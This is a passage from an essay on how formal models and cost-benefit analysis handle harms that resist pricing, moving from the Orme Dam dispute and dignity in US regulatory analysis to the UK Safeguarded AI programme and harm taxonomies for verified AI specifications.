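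The philosopher Joseph Raz calls values like this *constitutive incommensurables*. Someone who would sell a friendship at the right price has misunderstood what friendship is, so believing that friends are not for sale is part of being a friend. In the same way, refusing to price the land was part of being Yavapai. An analyst who assigns the land a monetary value, however large, therefore records something the Yavapai regard as false.

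The government's tentative offer was about $33 million, or roughly $1,900 an acre. Some officials and politicians thought the tribe was refusing to negotiate in order to get more money. In a review of Espeland's later book, the sociologist Frank Dobbin describes a view of politics in which all parties are interchangeable and weigh costs and benefits the same way. Anyone who holds that view would naturally interpret the refusal as bargaining.

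The Yavapai also objected that the study did not account for broken promises. One man asked where in all these studies anyone had written that you shouldn't break a promise. According to Espeland, this was because the method compared the future effects of each plan, and a promise made in 1903 is in the past whichever plan the government chooses.

This explanation doesn't apply to every formal model. The past is the same under every plan, but only some plans break the promise. The Bureau could have added a yes-or-no variable for whether the government keeps its word, and a rulebook for a self-driving car already scores whole sequences of events. In the Social Well-Being Account, though, the promise would have received a weight like everything else, so large enough benefits would have justified breaking it, leaving the government barely bound by its word.

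Most residents cooperated with the study because they thought a boycott too risky, but they did not rely on the study. In September 1981, nearly 100 of them walked 32 miles to the state capitol in temperatures up to 110°F (43°C). They called the march the second Trail of Tears, in reference to the removal of 1875. They gave the governor a handwritten bark scroll, which they hoped would be hard to file away.

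### How the government dropped the dam

By then the dam's practical case was weak. In the 1960s, Morris Udall, an Arizona congressman who supported the wider project, had learned from the Bureau's engineers that the project would work without Orme Dam. Supporters put more emphasis on flood control after serious floods between 1978 and 1980. But Matsui reports that the Army Corps of Engineers found the dam would not have prevented the 1978 flood damage in Phoenix. Taxpayers' groups said the dam would cost more than it was worth, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Orme dam and the Yavapai*.

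James Watt, the Secretary of the Interior, had to decide whether to build the Orme Dam. The Fountain Hills Times' *Watt stopped in Fountain Hills before Orme decision* quotes him telling a local crowd that environmentalists and Indians would sue if he chose the dam, and that most of Arizona's delegation in Congress would be enraged if he dropped it. On 12 November 1981, he chose an alternative, Plan 6, which involved raising one existing dam, replacing another and building a new one, Cliff Dam, on a different site. The Department of the Interior's *Watt Announces Options for Continuation of Central Arizona Project* (1981) called the decision tentative, but a later secretary, William Clark, confirmed it.

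Watt's three reasons were that Plan 6 had strong local support, met the project's legal obligations, and avoided the effects on the Fort McDowell tribe. He cited those effects without quantifying them.

Opponents had expected the study to recommend the dam. Earlier in 1981, Cultural Survival, an organisation that supports indigenous peoples, predicted that the study would probably do so because of the business interests behind the dam, even though cheaper alternatives existed. The study did not recommend it, which is some evidence that the study was more than a formality.

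It is much harder to say which part of the study mattered. The march, the threatened lawsuits, the endangered eagles that nested along the river and the wish to save money all added to the pressure against building the dam. Espeland criticizes the weighting but gives great credit to the law's requirement to prepare alternatives. Without it, she writes, nobody would have devised the compromise, and the Bureau would surely have built Orme Dam if it had found no acceptable substitute.

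The Yavapai objections did not change how the Bureau of Reclamation works. Espeland wrote in 1994 that the Bureau's methods had spread further than ever, and the Bureau's *Trade-Off Analysis Methodology to Evaluate Alternatives for Water Resource Management* (2021) shows that it was still developing them four decades after the decision.

### Does a weight put the loss up for sale?

Critics can argue from this case that the usual fix for a missing harm, adding a variable for it, may misstate the harm. Once the harm has a variable, enough of some other good can offset it in the model.

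A small invented example shows how far this holds. Suppose each plan has a rating b for its water benefits, from 0 to 1, and a rating k, which is 1 if the Yavapai keep their land and 0 if they lose it. With a weight w on the land, the score is

(1 − w) · b + w · k.

Orme Dam has full benefits but floods the land. A set of other dams has benefits of 0.85 and doesn't flood the land. Building nothing also avoids flooding the land but has no benefits.

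| Weight on the land | Orme Dam | Other dams | No dam | Best plan | Best plan without the other dams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 | Orme Dam | Orme Dam |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.10 | Orme Dam | Orme Dam |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.20 | Other dams | Orme Dam |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.60 | Other dams | No dam |

The first row shows what happens when planners leave the Yavapai out, as the Bureau did for thirty years. Omitting a loss has the same effect on the total as giving it a weight of zero, so even a weight that is far too low leaves the Yavapai no worse off in this calculation than omission does. A weight of about 0.13 saves the land if the other dams are an option, but without them the weight has to exceed 0.5. This supports Espeland's view of the alternatives, since adding one plan to the list did as much for the land here as quadrupling its weight.

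In the last row, no possible water benefit can offset the loss, because b cannot rise above 1. The critics' claim is therefore not true of every score. But the protection depends on that limit. Without it, flooding the reservation scores higher than building nothing once the gain in b exceeds w/(1 − w), which is 1.5 when w is 0.6. If a bigger dam had twice the benefits of Orme Dam and engineers extended the scale to 2, flooding the land would score 0.8 and building nothing would score 0.6.

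The offsetting comes from adding the ratings together. The variable k records only whether the Yavapai keep their land, a fact they would hardly dispute, and any rule that protected the land would need the same information. So the critics have a good case against weights but a much weaker one against including variables such as k.

Giving a loss a weight can also do damage outside the calculation. It encourages other people to ask what would make up for the loss, and the Yavapai spent years explaining that nothing would. It can also make officials feel they have dealt with a loss because it appears in the total, as the 1976 analysis might have done if the tribe had stayed quiet.

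### Forbidding the loss instead

A specification could forbid any plan that would put reservation land under water. Engineers can check this with a map and a forecast of the water level. They don't have to know why the land matters or how much, so nobody has to describe its worth in terms the Yavapai would reject. The rule applies however large the dam's benefits are, so supporters can't override it by exaggerating them, and planners have a reason to look for other sites.

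The rule is an outer cover, because it protects a gravel pit on the reservation as strictly as a grave. It is also rigid, since flooding one acre for an hour would break it just as flooding the whole reservation would. Engineers might therefore want to allow small or brief floods, but then someone would have to decide how large or long a flood must be to count as harm.

Risk causes a deeper problem. Rivers flood and dams occasionally fail, so no plan can reduce the chance of water on the reservation to zero. A verifier would need a limit, such as one flood in a thousand years, and tightening it to one in ten thousand would cost money that could protect other people. Choosing the limit therefore still involves a trade-off, but a narrower one than the Bureau's, because a limit on accidental floods could not justify flooding the land on purpose.

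A prohibition can also prevent the people it protects from doing something they want. A flat ban on flooding the land would have stopped the Yavapai from building a small reservoir of their own, had they one day wanted one. A better rule might forbid flooding the land *without the community's consent*. The verifier would then need the result of a vote held by the tribe, which requires no estimate of value.

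Consent is also hard to establish. Matsui notes that the 57 votes for the dam in 1976 presumably came from members who lived off the reservation, so the result partly depends on who may vote. The dam would also have taken 1,750 acres from the neighbouring Salt River reservation, where some leaders welcomed it. If officials supply the result, someone has to check their account, as the false report of 1969 shows.

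### When two prohibitions conflict

Supporters of the dam could also propose a prohibition. Bob Stump, an Arizona congressman, said in 1981 that the issue was whether 76 Fort McDowell families must move to protect hundreds of thousands of people from floods. Suppose the specification forbids both flooding the reservation and leaving Phoenix exposed to a flood of a given size. If every plan breaks one of these rules, no plan meets the specification.

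Ranking the rules, as rulebooks do, would settle the choice between plans. If flood protection comes first, a plan that floods the whole reservation beats one that leaves slightly more of Phoenix at risk. If the reservation comes first, no number of threatened homes in Phoenix can justify flooding an acre of it. People who find both results unacceptable are willing to trade one goal against the other at some point, and a weight is one way to state that point openly.

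Choosing between the rules is necessary only if they conflict. Stump's version assumed that Orme Dam would protect Phoenix and that nothing else could. The Corps' finding about the 1978 flood cast doubt on the first assumption, and Plan 6 challenged the second by offering another way to protect the city. With an explicit model, engineers can test whether some other plan satisfies both rules.

Plan 6 avoided one conflict but created another when environmental groups sued over it. In June 1987, those groups and Arizona's delegation in Congress agreed to drop Cliff Dam. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation and Arizona* says the agreement allowed the government to study other ways to provide the flood control, water and dam safety expected from Cliff Dam. By 1996 the Bureau had raised Roosevelt Dam by 77 feet, which provided the extra water storage it had once wanted from Orme Dam.

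If a wide search finds no plan that satisfies both rules, formal methods can't determine which rule to relax. They can show officials that a choice is necessary and which plans satisfy each rule. Someone then has to make the choice in public and answer for it, which requires the personal judgement that, according to Porter, officials use numbers to avoid.

### Hard to measure, or not for measuring

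Some of the losses at Fort McDowell were hard to measure, but nobody thinks that measuring them wrongs anyone. The same is true of the beetles in a field, which an English council can count by sending someone with traps. Archaeologists surveyed the rivers for remains of the ancient Hohokam people and found ball courts, stone dwellings and irrigation canals. More surveys would have given the Bureau a better idea of what the reservoir would cover.

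The Yavapai objected to pricing their land, so a more careful survey of what they would accept for it would only have repeated the offence. It might have helped to ask them first how the study should treat the land. Analysts could then have recorded the answer as a limit on the plans instead of a rating.

The refusal also did not extend to all monetary valuation. The Yavapai ran about 800 head of cattle, sold sand and gravel, and produced some 20 tons of honey a year. A model could have counted lost honey in dollars without offending anyone. Minnie Williams, a resident, wrote to a Senate committee that inflation was reducing the value of money while land was becoming more valuable. Clinton Pattea, the tribal chairman in 1980, called the land a "resource for our lives" and denied that it was a "commodity". An analyst would have had to distinguish the land from commodities such as honey in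 roughly the same way.

Any group has an incentive to claim that its losses are beyond price, because it would gain a veto if officials accepted the claim. A homeowner who says that no sum would be enough may accept a higher offer a week later. Officials can check whether a refusal survives better offers, and whether it comes from the whole community or only from its leaders. At Fort McDowell, 100 residents voted against the dam in an unofficial count in 1973, and 140 did in 1975. One person voted for it across the two counts.

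## Human dignity in US cost-benefit analysis

Many Yavapai objected to having their land valued on the same scale as water and money. When American agencies cannot price a harm, they can instead describe it in words and let an official judge whether preventing it is worth the cost.

Executive Order 13563, which President Obama signed in January 2011, makes this option explicit. An agency "may consider (and discuss qualitatively) values that are difficult or impossible to quantify", including fairness and human dignity (Federal Register, 2011). A person suffers a *dignitary harm* when others humiliate her or treat her as worth less than they are, even without physical or financial damage. An example is the harm to the patient whose diagnosis a hospital robot reads aloud.

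The order builds on Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which tells agencies to adopt a rule only if they reasonably conclude that its benefits "justify" its costs. "Justify" is weaker than "exceed" and leaves room for benefits that nobody has priced. The law professor Eric Posner writes in *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky* that the dignity clause implicitly let agencies issue rules that fail a formal cost-benefit test. Some commentators feared that agencies would issue such rules, and others hoped they would.

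### Five cents a use

An official who has only words on one side and dollars on the other still has to compare them. Break-even analysis makes the comparison easier by calculating how large the unpriced benefit would have to be to justify the cost. Let C be a rule's yearly cost, minus any benefits the agency can price, and let n be the number of occasions each year on which the rule protects someone. The rule breaks even if each occasion is worth

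v = C / n.

Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year and affects 200 million uses of a facility. It breaks even if its benefits are worth 5 cents a use. The official only has to decide whether avoiding a humiliation is worth at least 5 cents. If the same rule affected 20,000 uses, it would break even at $500 a use, and reasonable people might disagree about whether to adopt it.

The break-even value depends on what the analyst counts as an occasion. If only one use in a thousand would otherwise have been humiliating, the 200 million uses contain 200,000 humiliations, and the rule breaks even if preventing each one is worth $50. The rule and its cost are the same, but $50 is harder to accept without scrutiny than 5 cents.

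### Toilet rooms and school stages

In 2010, the year before Obama's order, the Department of Justice revised its rules on access to buildings for people with disabilities. In a published analysis of nearly 120 requirements across more than 65 types of facility, the department estimated benefits of $22.0 billion and costs of $12.8 billion over the life of the rules, using a 7% annual discount rate.

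The analysts priced the benefits mainly by the time they saved. If a new layout saved a wheelchair user two minutes, for example, they multiplied those minutes by a standard value of time. When a requirement also made a visit more pleasant, they added a premium taken from studies of what people would pay for better public transport.

The analysis did not assign a monetary value to stigma or humiliation. Its examples include a wheelchair user who can use a restaurant's single-user toilet room without help for the first time, and a pupil who can go straight onto the school stage with classmates instead of taking a "back alley" route.

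For the rules as a whole, this omission changed nothing, because the priced benefits already exceeded the costs. Some individual requirements looked much worse:

| Requirement | Priced benefits minus costs | The same, allowing for existing state and local codes |
|---|---|---|
| Space around the toilet, door opening outwards | −$898 million | −$454 million |
| Space around the toilet, door opening inwards | −$975 million | −$266 million |
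| Accessible route to stages | −$152 million | −$97 million |

The losses in the last column are smaller because many places already required the same thing, so the federal rules added less cost there.

The space matters to people who move sideways from a wheelchair onto the toilet. The department's explanation, copied on the disability-access website Corada as *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis*, says the change might let such a person use the toilet at a local coffee shop for the first time. For rooms with an outward-opening door, the department estimated the cost at $32.6 million a year and the number of uses at 677 million, according to another extract on Corada. To justify the cost, users would have to value safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under 5 cents a visit. The annual cost appears to be the $454 million shortfall spread over the life of the rules. If so,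 it already accounts for the time people save.

The 677 million figure came from an expert panel's estimates and the department's own experience. If the true number were a tenth of that, the rule would break even at 48 cents a visit. If also only one visit in a hundred would otherwise have been humiliating, it would break even at about $48 per humiliation. Hardly anyone would hesitate over 5 cents, and many people would still think $48 worth paying, but they would have to consider it.

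### A price for prison rape

The Department of Justice used break-even analysis again in 2012 for national standards to prevent rape in prisons. This time it assigned a dollar value to each victim and calculated how many people the standards would have to protect for the benefits to equal the costs.

The Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) estimated that more than 209,400 people had suffered sexual abuse in American prisons, jails and juvenile centres in 2008. Compliance with the standards by every institution would cost $468.5 million a year. Studies of how much the public would pay to reduce crimes such as rape suggested a value of about $310,000 for sparing one adult the most serious category of abuse. The analysts also estimated how much compensation a victim would accept, at $480,000 for an adult and $675,000 for a juvenile. These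 figures combined the costs of medical and mental health care with a sum for pain and suffering, drawn mainly from jury awards.

Based on the compensation figures, and lower prices for less serious abuse, ending all of this abuse would be worth at least $52 billion a year. To break even, the standards would have to spare about 1,671 people a year, less than 1% of the 2008 total. Other ways of counting victims and pricing the abuse raised that number to as many as 2,329. The department thought it reasonable to expect at least that much improvement from full compliance.

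Congress had based the law on the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, and the department wrote that dignity and equality "stand paramount" among the benefits it could not price. It also described, without pricing, the benefits to victims' families, prison staff and inmates who were not victims. But the priced benefits were enough to justify the standards, so omitting dignity would not have changed the result of the calculation.

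The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, called the department's discussion of the economics of rape "labored, distasteful, and gratuitous". The law itself forbade standards that would impose "substantial additional costs" on prisons. The group points out that the department addressed this requirement in three sentences, noting that spending would rise by less than 1%. The department put a dollar value on the victims' suffering to satisfy the executive orders.

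The pricing was distasteful, but it probably helped justify the standards. If the department had valued each victim at a tenth as much, the standards would have had to spare about 16,700 people a year, or 8% of the 2008 total, to justify their cost. Officials might have struggled to show that they would.

Publishing the categories of abuse also let people challenge them. Human Rights Watch's *Comments on the National Standards* discussed how the draft distinguished sex by force from sex by pressure. After public comment, the department revised its definitions and its pricing methods, and the estimates rose. In the final version, the most serious category for adults includes repeated nonconsensual acts even without force or injury.

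One of the standards generally bans male guards from patting down female inmates in adult prisons and jails. The department estimated that it would cost little or nothing, because most institutions already complied and the rest could choose the cheapest way to do so. When the cost is close to zero, any value above zero for the women's dignity is enough to justify the standard.

### Tribe, Bayefsky and Sunstein

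In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), the law professor Laurence Tribe opposed a proposal to have jurors combine evidence with a formula, partly because factors that are easy to measure would get more weight than they deserve, at the expense of factors that are hard to measure. For example, a juror might hear a precise probability that a palm print matches the defendant's but no figure for the possibility that someone framed him, and would then give the match too much weight. Donald (2015) similarly argues that cost-benefit analysis can displace difficult legal questions.

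The prison assessment gives Tribe's warning some support. The department called the benefits it could not price "some of the most important and consequential" of the rule, but gave them only about four pages, after about 27 on pricing and totaling the others. Page counts are a crude measure, since pricing a benefit takes more explaining than describing it, but a hurried reader would remember the $52 billion figure rather than the unpriced benefits.

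Rachel Bayefsky, in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis* (2014), argues against putting a monetary value on dignity. She acknowledges that a monetary value has some appeal because it would make dignity comparable with everything else in the analysis. An agency that has to produce a figure cannot justify an expensive rule merely by invoking a "squishy" idea. Her abstract, quoted in barnoldlaw's *Dignity and difference* (2014), contrasts cost-benefit analysis that seeks a monetary figure for dignity with analysis that considers dignity without one.

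There are good reasons to share her doubts. What people would pay to avoid a humiliation depends on their wealth, so a poor wheelchair user's dignity would count for less than a rich one's. Analysts can avoid this by using the same average value for everyone, but someone may still object, as the Yavapai did about their land, that treating dignity as something money can buy misunderstands it.

In *The Limits of Quantification*, Cass Sunstein defends break-even analysis as a way to proceed with limited information. He wants agencies to adopt an approach that "quantifies what can be quantified, acknowledges what cannot", and then uses the break-even point to guide the decision. Sunstein is not neutral, since he ran the White House office that reviews regulations when the Justice Department issued both of these rules, but his argument does not depend on his neutrality. An official who refuses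 to calculate still has to accept or reject the rule, and without the 5-cent figure she might reject it because $32.6 million a year sounds like a lot.

Break-even analysis only partly avoids the objection to pricing dignity. An official who accepts a rule that costs five cents a use implies only that protecting someone's dignity is worth more than five cents, which doesn't put a price on it. But if she rejects a rule that costs $500 a use, she implies that avoiding the humiliation is worth less than $500. That sets an upper limit on its value, which is much closer to a price.

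Break-even analysis can also become an excuse to stop measuring benefits. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes it unless it diverts attention and money from research that would quantify the benefits. For the toilet-room estimate, researchers could ask wheelchair users how often they decide not to go out because they expect to find no toilet they can use. Their answers would replace a guess about the number of humiliations with a measurement, without requiring anyone to put a price on a humiliation.

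There is little evidence on how often unpriced benefits change a decision. Both of the Justice Department's rules would have passed as a whole without them. Unpriced benefits are more likely to have made a difference to the toilet-room and stage requirements, which the department kept even though their priced benefits fell well short of their costs. But the department was also adopting guidelines that another federal body, the Access Board, had published in 2004, and it might have kept the requirements for that reason alone.

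### After the changes of 2025

The dignity clause appears to still be in force. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records that in 2025 President Trump revoked a different order, Executive Order 14094, which President Biden had issued in 2023. The Center for Progressive Reform concluded that Trump seemed to intend to keep Executive Order 12866, at least for now.

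The White House's guidance on these analyses, Circular A-4, has changed more. Cordes (2026), who reviewed a draft of the 2023 revision, describes the circular as a durable framework across six presidential administrations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revised version applied to proposed rules from March 2024. The Office of Management and Budget withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 original. The older text also recommends break-even analysis, which it calls threshold analysis, so agencies can still use the method.

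However, agencies have less reason to consider dignity. The clause says only that they "may" do so. A deregulation order from early 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) also requires agencies to estimate the total costs or savings of each regulation they issue or repeal. That estimate would include the toilet-room requirement as a cost of $32.6 million a year but would leave out the benefit to people who could now use the toilet.

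### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

The option to describe a benefit only in words also lets an agency drop a monetary value it already has. On 12 January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published an analysis of a new rule on gas-burning turbines. *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, reports that the agency would no longer put a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particulate matter, which are linked to asthma, heart and lung disease and early death.

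In the passage quoted by The Republic, the EPA said it would keep quantifying emissions until it was "confident enough in the modeling to properly monetize those impacts", but it set no date. It did not say that the benefits were zero. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that, according to an internal email, the quoted language would go into the analysis of every proposal from the EPA's air office.

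The EPA's reason was that its earlier estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. A single figure for lives saved can look more exact than it is, but the usual remedy is to publish a range. Critics say the agency already had ways to account for the uncertainty. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* notes that the EPA had used these peer-reviewed methods for decades.

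An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not monetizing an effect "DOES NOT equal not considering" it. That is true in principle, and defenders of the dignity clause would say the same. But the Justice Department set its unpriced benefits beside priced benefits that already exceeded the costs. By contrast, the EPA gave health a weight of zero when it repealed stricter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. It gave a figure for the money companies would save but no comparable figure for health, according to National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026).

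Break-even analysis would have suited the EPA's problem well. Suppose repealing a rule saves companies $100 million a year, and the agency values each death avoided at $10 million. The repeal breaks even at ten extra deaths a year. The agency could be very unsure of the exact toll and still judge whether it is likely to exceed ten. But it would need at least a rough estimate of deaths, and Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), an opinion article first published in Slate, says the agency has stopped producing one. The article adds that the EPA has since extended the practice to nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide, and to rules on vehicles and wood products.

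The law may not prevent this. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* explains that the duty to weigh costs and benefits came from executive orders, and that the EPA does not need a cost-benefit analysis to set air quality rules. Courts can still overturn a decision if an agency ignored an important part of the problem. Two challenges to the mercury repeal, one from environmental and health groups and one from a coalition of states, were before a federal appeals court in June 2026. The EPA announced in writing that it was leaving the prices out, which at least gives the challengers a statement to contest.

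### What a closed door costs a care home

With break-even analysis, the designers of a verified system can account for dignity without putting a price on it. Suppose a care home has a robot that helps residents wash, and the robot's specification covers falls and scalding. The staff propose adding a rule that the robot must not start until the door is shut and nobody else is in the room. The world model already has variables for the door and the people present, so engineers can state the rule exactly.

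They then search for the best controller under each specification. The robot can help with 60 washes a day without the new rule, but only 54 with it, because it has to wait for people to leave. Carers would have to do the other six in private, at 20 minutes each, which is two hours of work a day. Spread over 60 residents, privacy adds an average of two minutes of carers' time per wash.

The engineers should take that figure to the residents, their families and the manager, and explain what the carers would otherwise do with the two hours. These people already have to decide how to use the carers' time, so they can answer without putting a price on dignity. They may also know how to reduce the time needed. If someone suggests washing residents while their roommates are at breakfast, the engineers can run the search again, and if the robot then manages all 60, nobody has to give anything up.

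## The UK Safeguarded AI programme and adding harms in the open

The care home could add a privacy rule because its robot had a written specification and a model with variables for the door and the people in the room. If the robot had instead learned to wash residents by imitating recordings of carers, the staff would have had no rule to amend. They could have retrained it on recordings of washes behind closed doors, but they could have found out what it had learned only by testing it, and a hundred private washes would not have shown what it would do when a door was broken.

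That contrast gives engineers their best reply to critics who say that formal models exclude harms. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Without one, the assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the system's design. In other safety-critical industries, developers must state every premise behind their claim that a system meets society's limits on risk, and regulators and the public can challenge those premises. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI, because people cannot democratically oversee a system whose makers specify and test it by opaque or secret procedures.

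Proof certificates also help people who distrust each other. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the checking program can be only a few hundred lines long, so an outsider doesn't have to understand the AI system or the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, some of which countries ratified largely because they could verify each other's actions.

The outsider does have to understand the specification, though. As AI systems take over proving, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will need to audit carefully. Omissions are harder to audit than what a document contains. Anyone can search a dam's rules for the word "ceremony" and find it missing, but only someone who knows about the ceremony would think to search for it.

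Companies can also publish principles in plain language and train a system to follow them. The public can argue about those principles, but it is hard to trace how any of them affected a particular decision. With an explicit specification, someone who had to run from the riverbank could find the rule that allowed the release and propose a different one.

### From gatekeepers to tools

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme has £59 million in funding and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

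In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann gives two reasons for changing the programme. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools that any AI system could use. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The programme also dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes, and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

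Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. Verified software such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. But people mostly agree about what counts as harm in cybersecurity, so success would be little evidence of whether a community could get a ceremony included in the model of a dam. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

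One of these tools is a common modelling language. Engineers describe flowing water with differential equations, random events with Markov processes and factory steps with diagrams called Petri nets. The programme aims to build a single foundation for expressing and combining all of these. Ammann compares its highest ambition to the relational model of 1970, the basis of the SQL database language. At the dam, the engineers' equations and the community's calendar could then be part of the same model.

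The language also has to express specifications. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. That comparison works for many harms, but not when a robotaxi delays a fire engine by standing still, because the robotaxi is already doing nothing.

A second tool is version control, which records every change to a document and lets people work on separate copies, or branches, before merging them. Ammann wants to apply this to models, specifications and proofs. If two changes conflict, the system should identify the constraint they violate. It should also keep abandoned branches. A rejected branch would show that someone had proposed a rule for the ceremony, which an ordinary certificate would not show.

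The programme also includes elicitation tools, which should help people state their goals and requirements, including knowledge that they have never written down or that several people share. Auditing tools should show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann's programme also funds six teams to work on social questions. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick studies how to combine people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on how groups can deliberate about specifications. The other four teams work on AI that follows the law, better formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and verification that protects privacy. The programme's introduction to the teams gives their project titles but lists no publications.

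The programme's most detailed account of an application concerns drug supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, then built a software library and mathematical models. The account mentions neither a list of harms for these models nor a harm added at an outsider's request, so it gives no example of the public correction that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. The models may still have such a list. The choice of interviewees also matters, because a logistics manager who knows which shipments arrive late may not know what a patient went through during a week without the drug.

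### Noticing the harm

Suppose a verified controller runs the dam and its model is public. Someone has to notice that the ceremony is missing from the model before anyone can add it. A published list of harms could prompt the engineers to look for such omissions.

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, sort 69 specific harms into nine types:

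- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

Work on the taxonomy began in June 2023 and drew on more than 1,500 incidents and issues in AIAAIC, a public repository. More than 25 volunteers joined. In nine rounds of testing, the group labelled 39 incidents over a thousand times in total, looked for cases where their labels differed, and revised the definitions. They had not yet tried the taxonomy on anyone outside the group.

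The breadth of such a list is useful. Of the eight other taxonomies that Abercrombie and colleagues compare with theirs, six include physical harm but only three include environmental harm. An engineer who used one of the five that leave it out would not be reminded to consider harm to the river.

Even so, the ruined ceremony could go unrecorded. The taxonomy defines societal and cultural harms as those that affect how societies, communities and economies function, and a community can go on functioning after a ceremony is ruined. The repository also depends on media, legal and research reports, so if none of them cover the ceremony, it adds nothing to the evidence behind the categories.

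*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) gives a more detailed list, HARM66+, with 66 harms in eleven categories, including harm to ecosystems, plants, heritage and community bonds. An engineer who read "Heritage and Artistic Integrity Harm" might well ask whether that kind of harm happens on the riverbank.

Khan and Prithula report that their list covers all the harms in the AIAAIC incidents, and they also tried it on harms from 16 major works of science fiction. They tested whether each category was needed and found that removing any one would leave some harms that the others could not express. This test can't reveal a missing category.

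They also compared the categories with eleven ethical theories. By their reading, ten directly condemn physical harm to people, but only six directly condemn environmental harm. The other five, including rights-based ethics and social contract theory, condemn it only under certain conditions. No category is directly condemned by all eleven theories, so designers who required full agreement could not list any harms.

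A checklist is most useful when the engineers discuss it with the people who use the bank. The engineers know to ask about heritage because it is on the list, and the people who use the bank can tell them that there is some there.

### Getting the right to propose it

Anyone can copy an open specification and add a rule to it, but somebody else decides whether the dam will run on that copy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that whoever writes the specification determines what an AI agent may do. A specification based on company policies may put the business's interests ahead of its users', and one based on regulations may lag behind the technology.

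Dantas and colleagues are right that writing a specification is a form of power, and version control doesn't take that power away from the operator. But a trained system also reflects somebody's choices, and it is harder to tell whose. As a remedy, Dantas and colleagues propose a public library of specifications with named authors and a record of versions, which is close to what Safeguarded AI is trying to build. Their objection therefore counts mainly against specifications that a company writes and keeps private.

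Two features of the programme could allow that. The tools are open by default, but Ammann accepts that applications may have proprietary or sensitive parts. She also wants certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information. A dam operator has good reason to hide details that would help an attacker. But if the operator also hid the specification, the community could confirm that the dam obeyed its rules without learning that none of those rules protected the ceremony.

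Once people can propose a rule, someone must combine their views. Suppose 60 people hold the ceremony and another 10,000 live in the valley. Everyone names a weight for the ceremony between 0 and 1. If the 60 all say 1 and everyone else says 0, an average that counts everyone equally is about 0.006. A weight that low will almost never change a decision, so the resulting threshold is idle.

Ammann is also interested in formal bargaining, where each side must do at least as well as it would without a deal. That could give the 60 more influence, but someone has to recognise them as a side and decide what happens if talks fail. If the dam carries on as before, only the operator can wait. Ammann lists contestability among the open problems, along with how institutions can keep these systems accountable after deployment.

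### From a name to a rule

A verifier cannot check "heritage harm" until someone turns the name into a *predicate*, a condition that is either true or false of each state or history in the model. That means deciding who or what can suffer the harm, which variables matter, how much is too much, and for how long.

| Name in HARM66+ | A possible rule | What the name leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heritage and Artistic Integrity Harm | While a ceremony is under way, the river at the bank flows at no more than 20 cubic metres a second | Which ceremonies count, which stretch of bank, how much water |
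| Ecosystem and Environmental Harm | The flow below the dam never stays under 3 cubic metres a second for more than two hours | Which species matter, how much water they need, how long they can wait |
| Loss of social privacy | The robot never starts a wash while a third person is in the room | Who counts as a third person, whether the resident can agree to an exception |

Khan and Prithula also list who can suffer harm, which helps with one of these decisions. Their list includes living individuals, the dead, religious and ethnic groups, animals and ecosystems. The engineers need people who know the place to help with the other decisions.

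Those people will probably state the rule in ordinary language, and few people have the skill to write it in logic. Language models can translate it, but not yet reliably. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translated descriptions into a standard language for planning problems. The translations were grammatically correct 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Translations into a logic that describes events over time had the right meaning 44.4% to 86.1% of the time, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities. These figures come from a few studies, and newer models may do better.

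A wrong translation can look reasonable. Suppose a member of the community says, "No high release until the ceremony is over." One translation forbids high releases while a ceremony is under way. Another forbids them until a ceremony ends. On a day with no ceremony, the second translation forbids high releases all day, because no ceremony ends.

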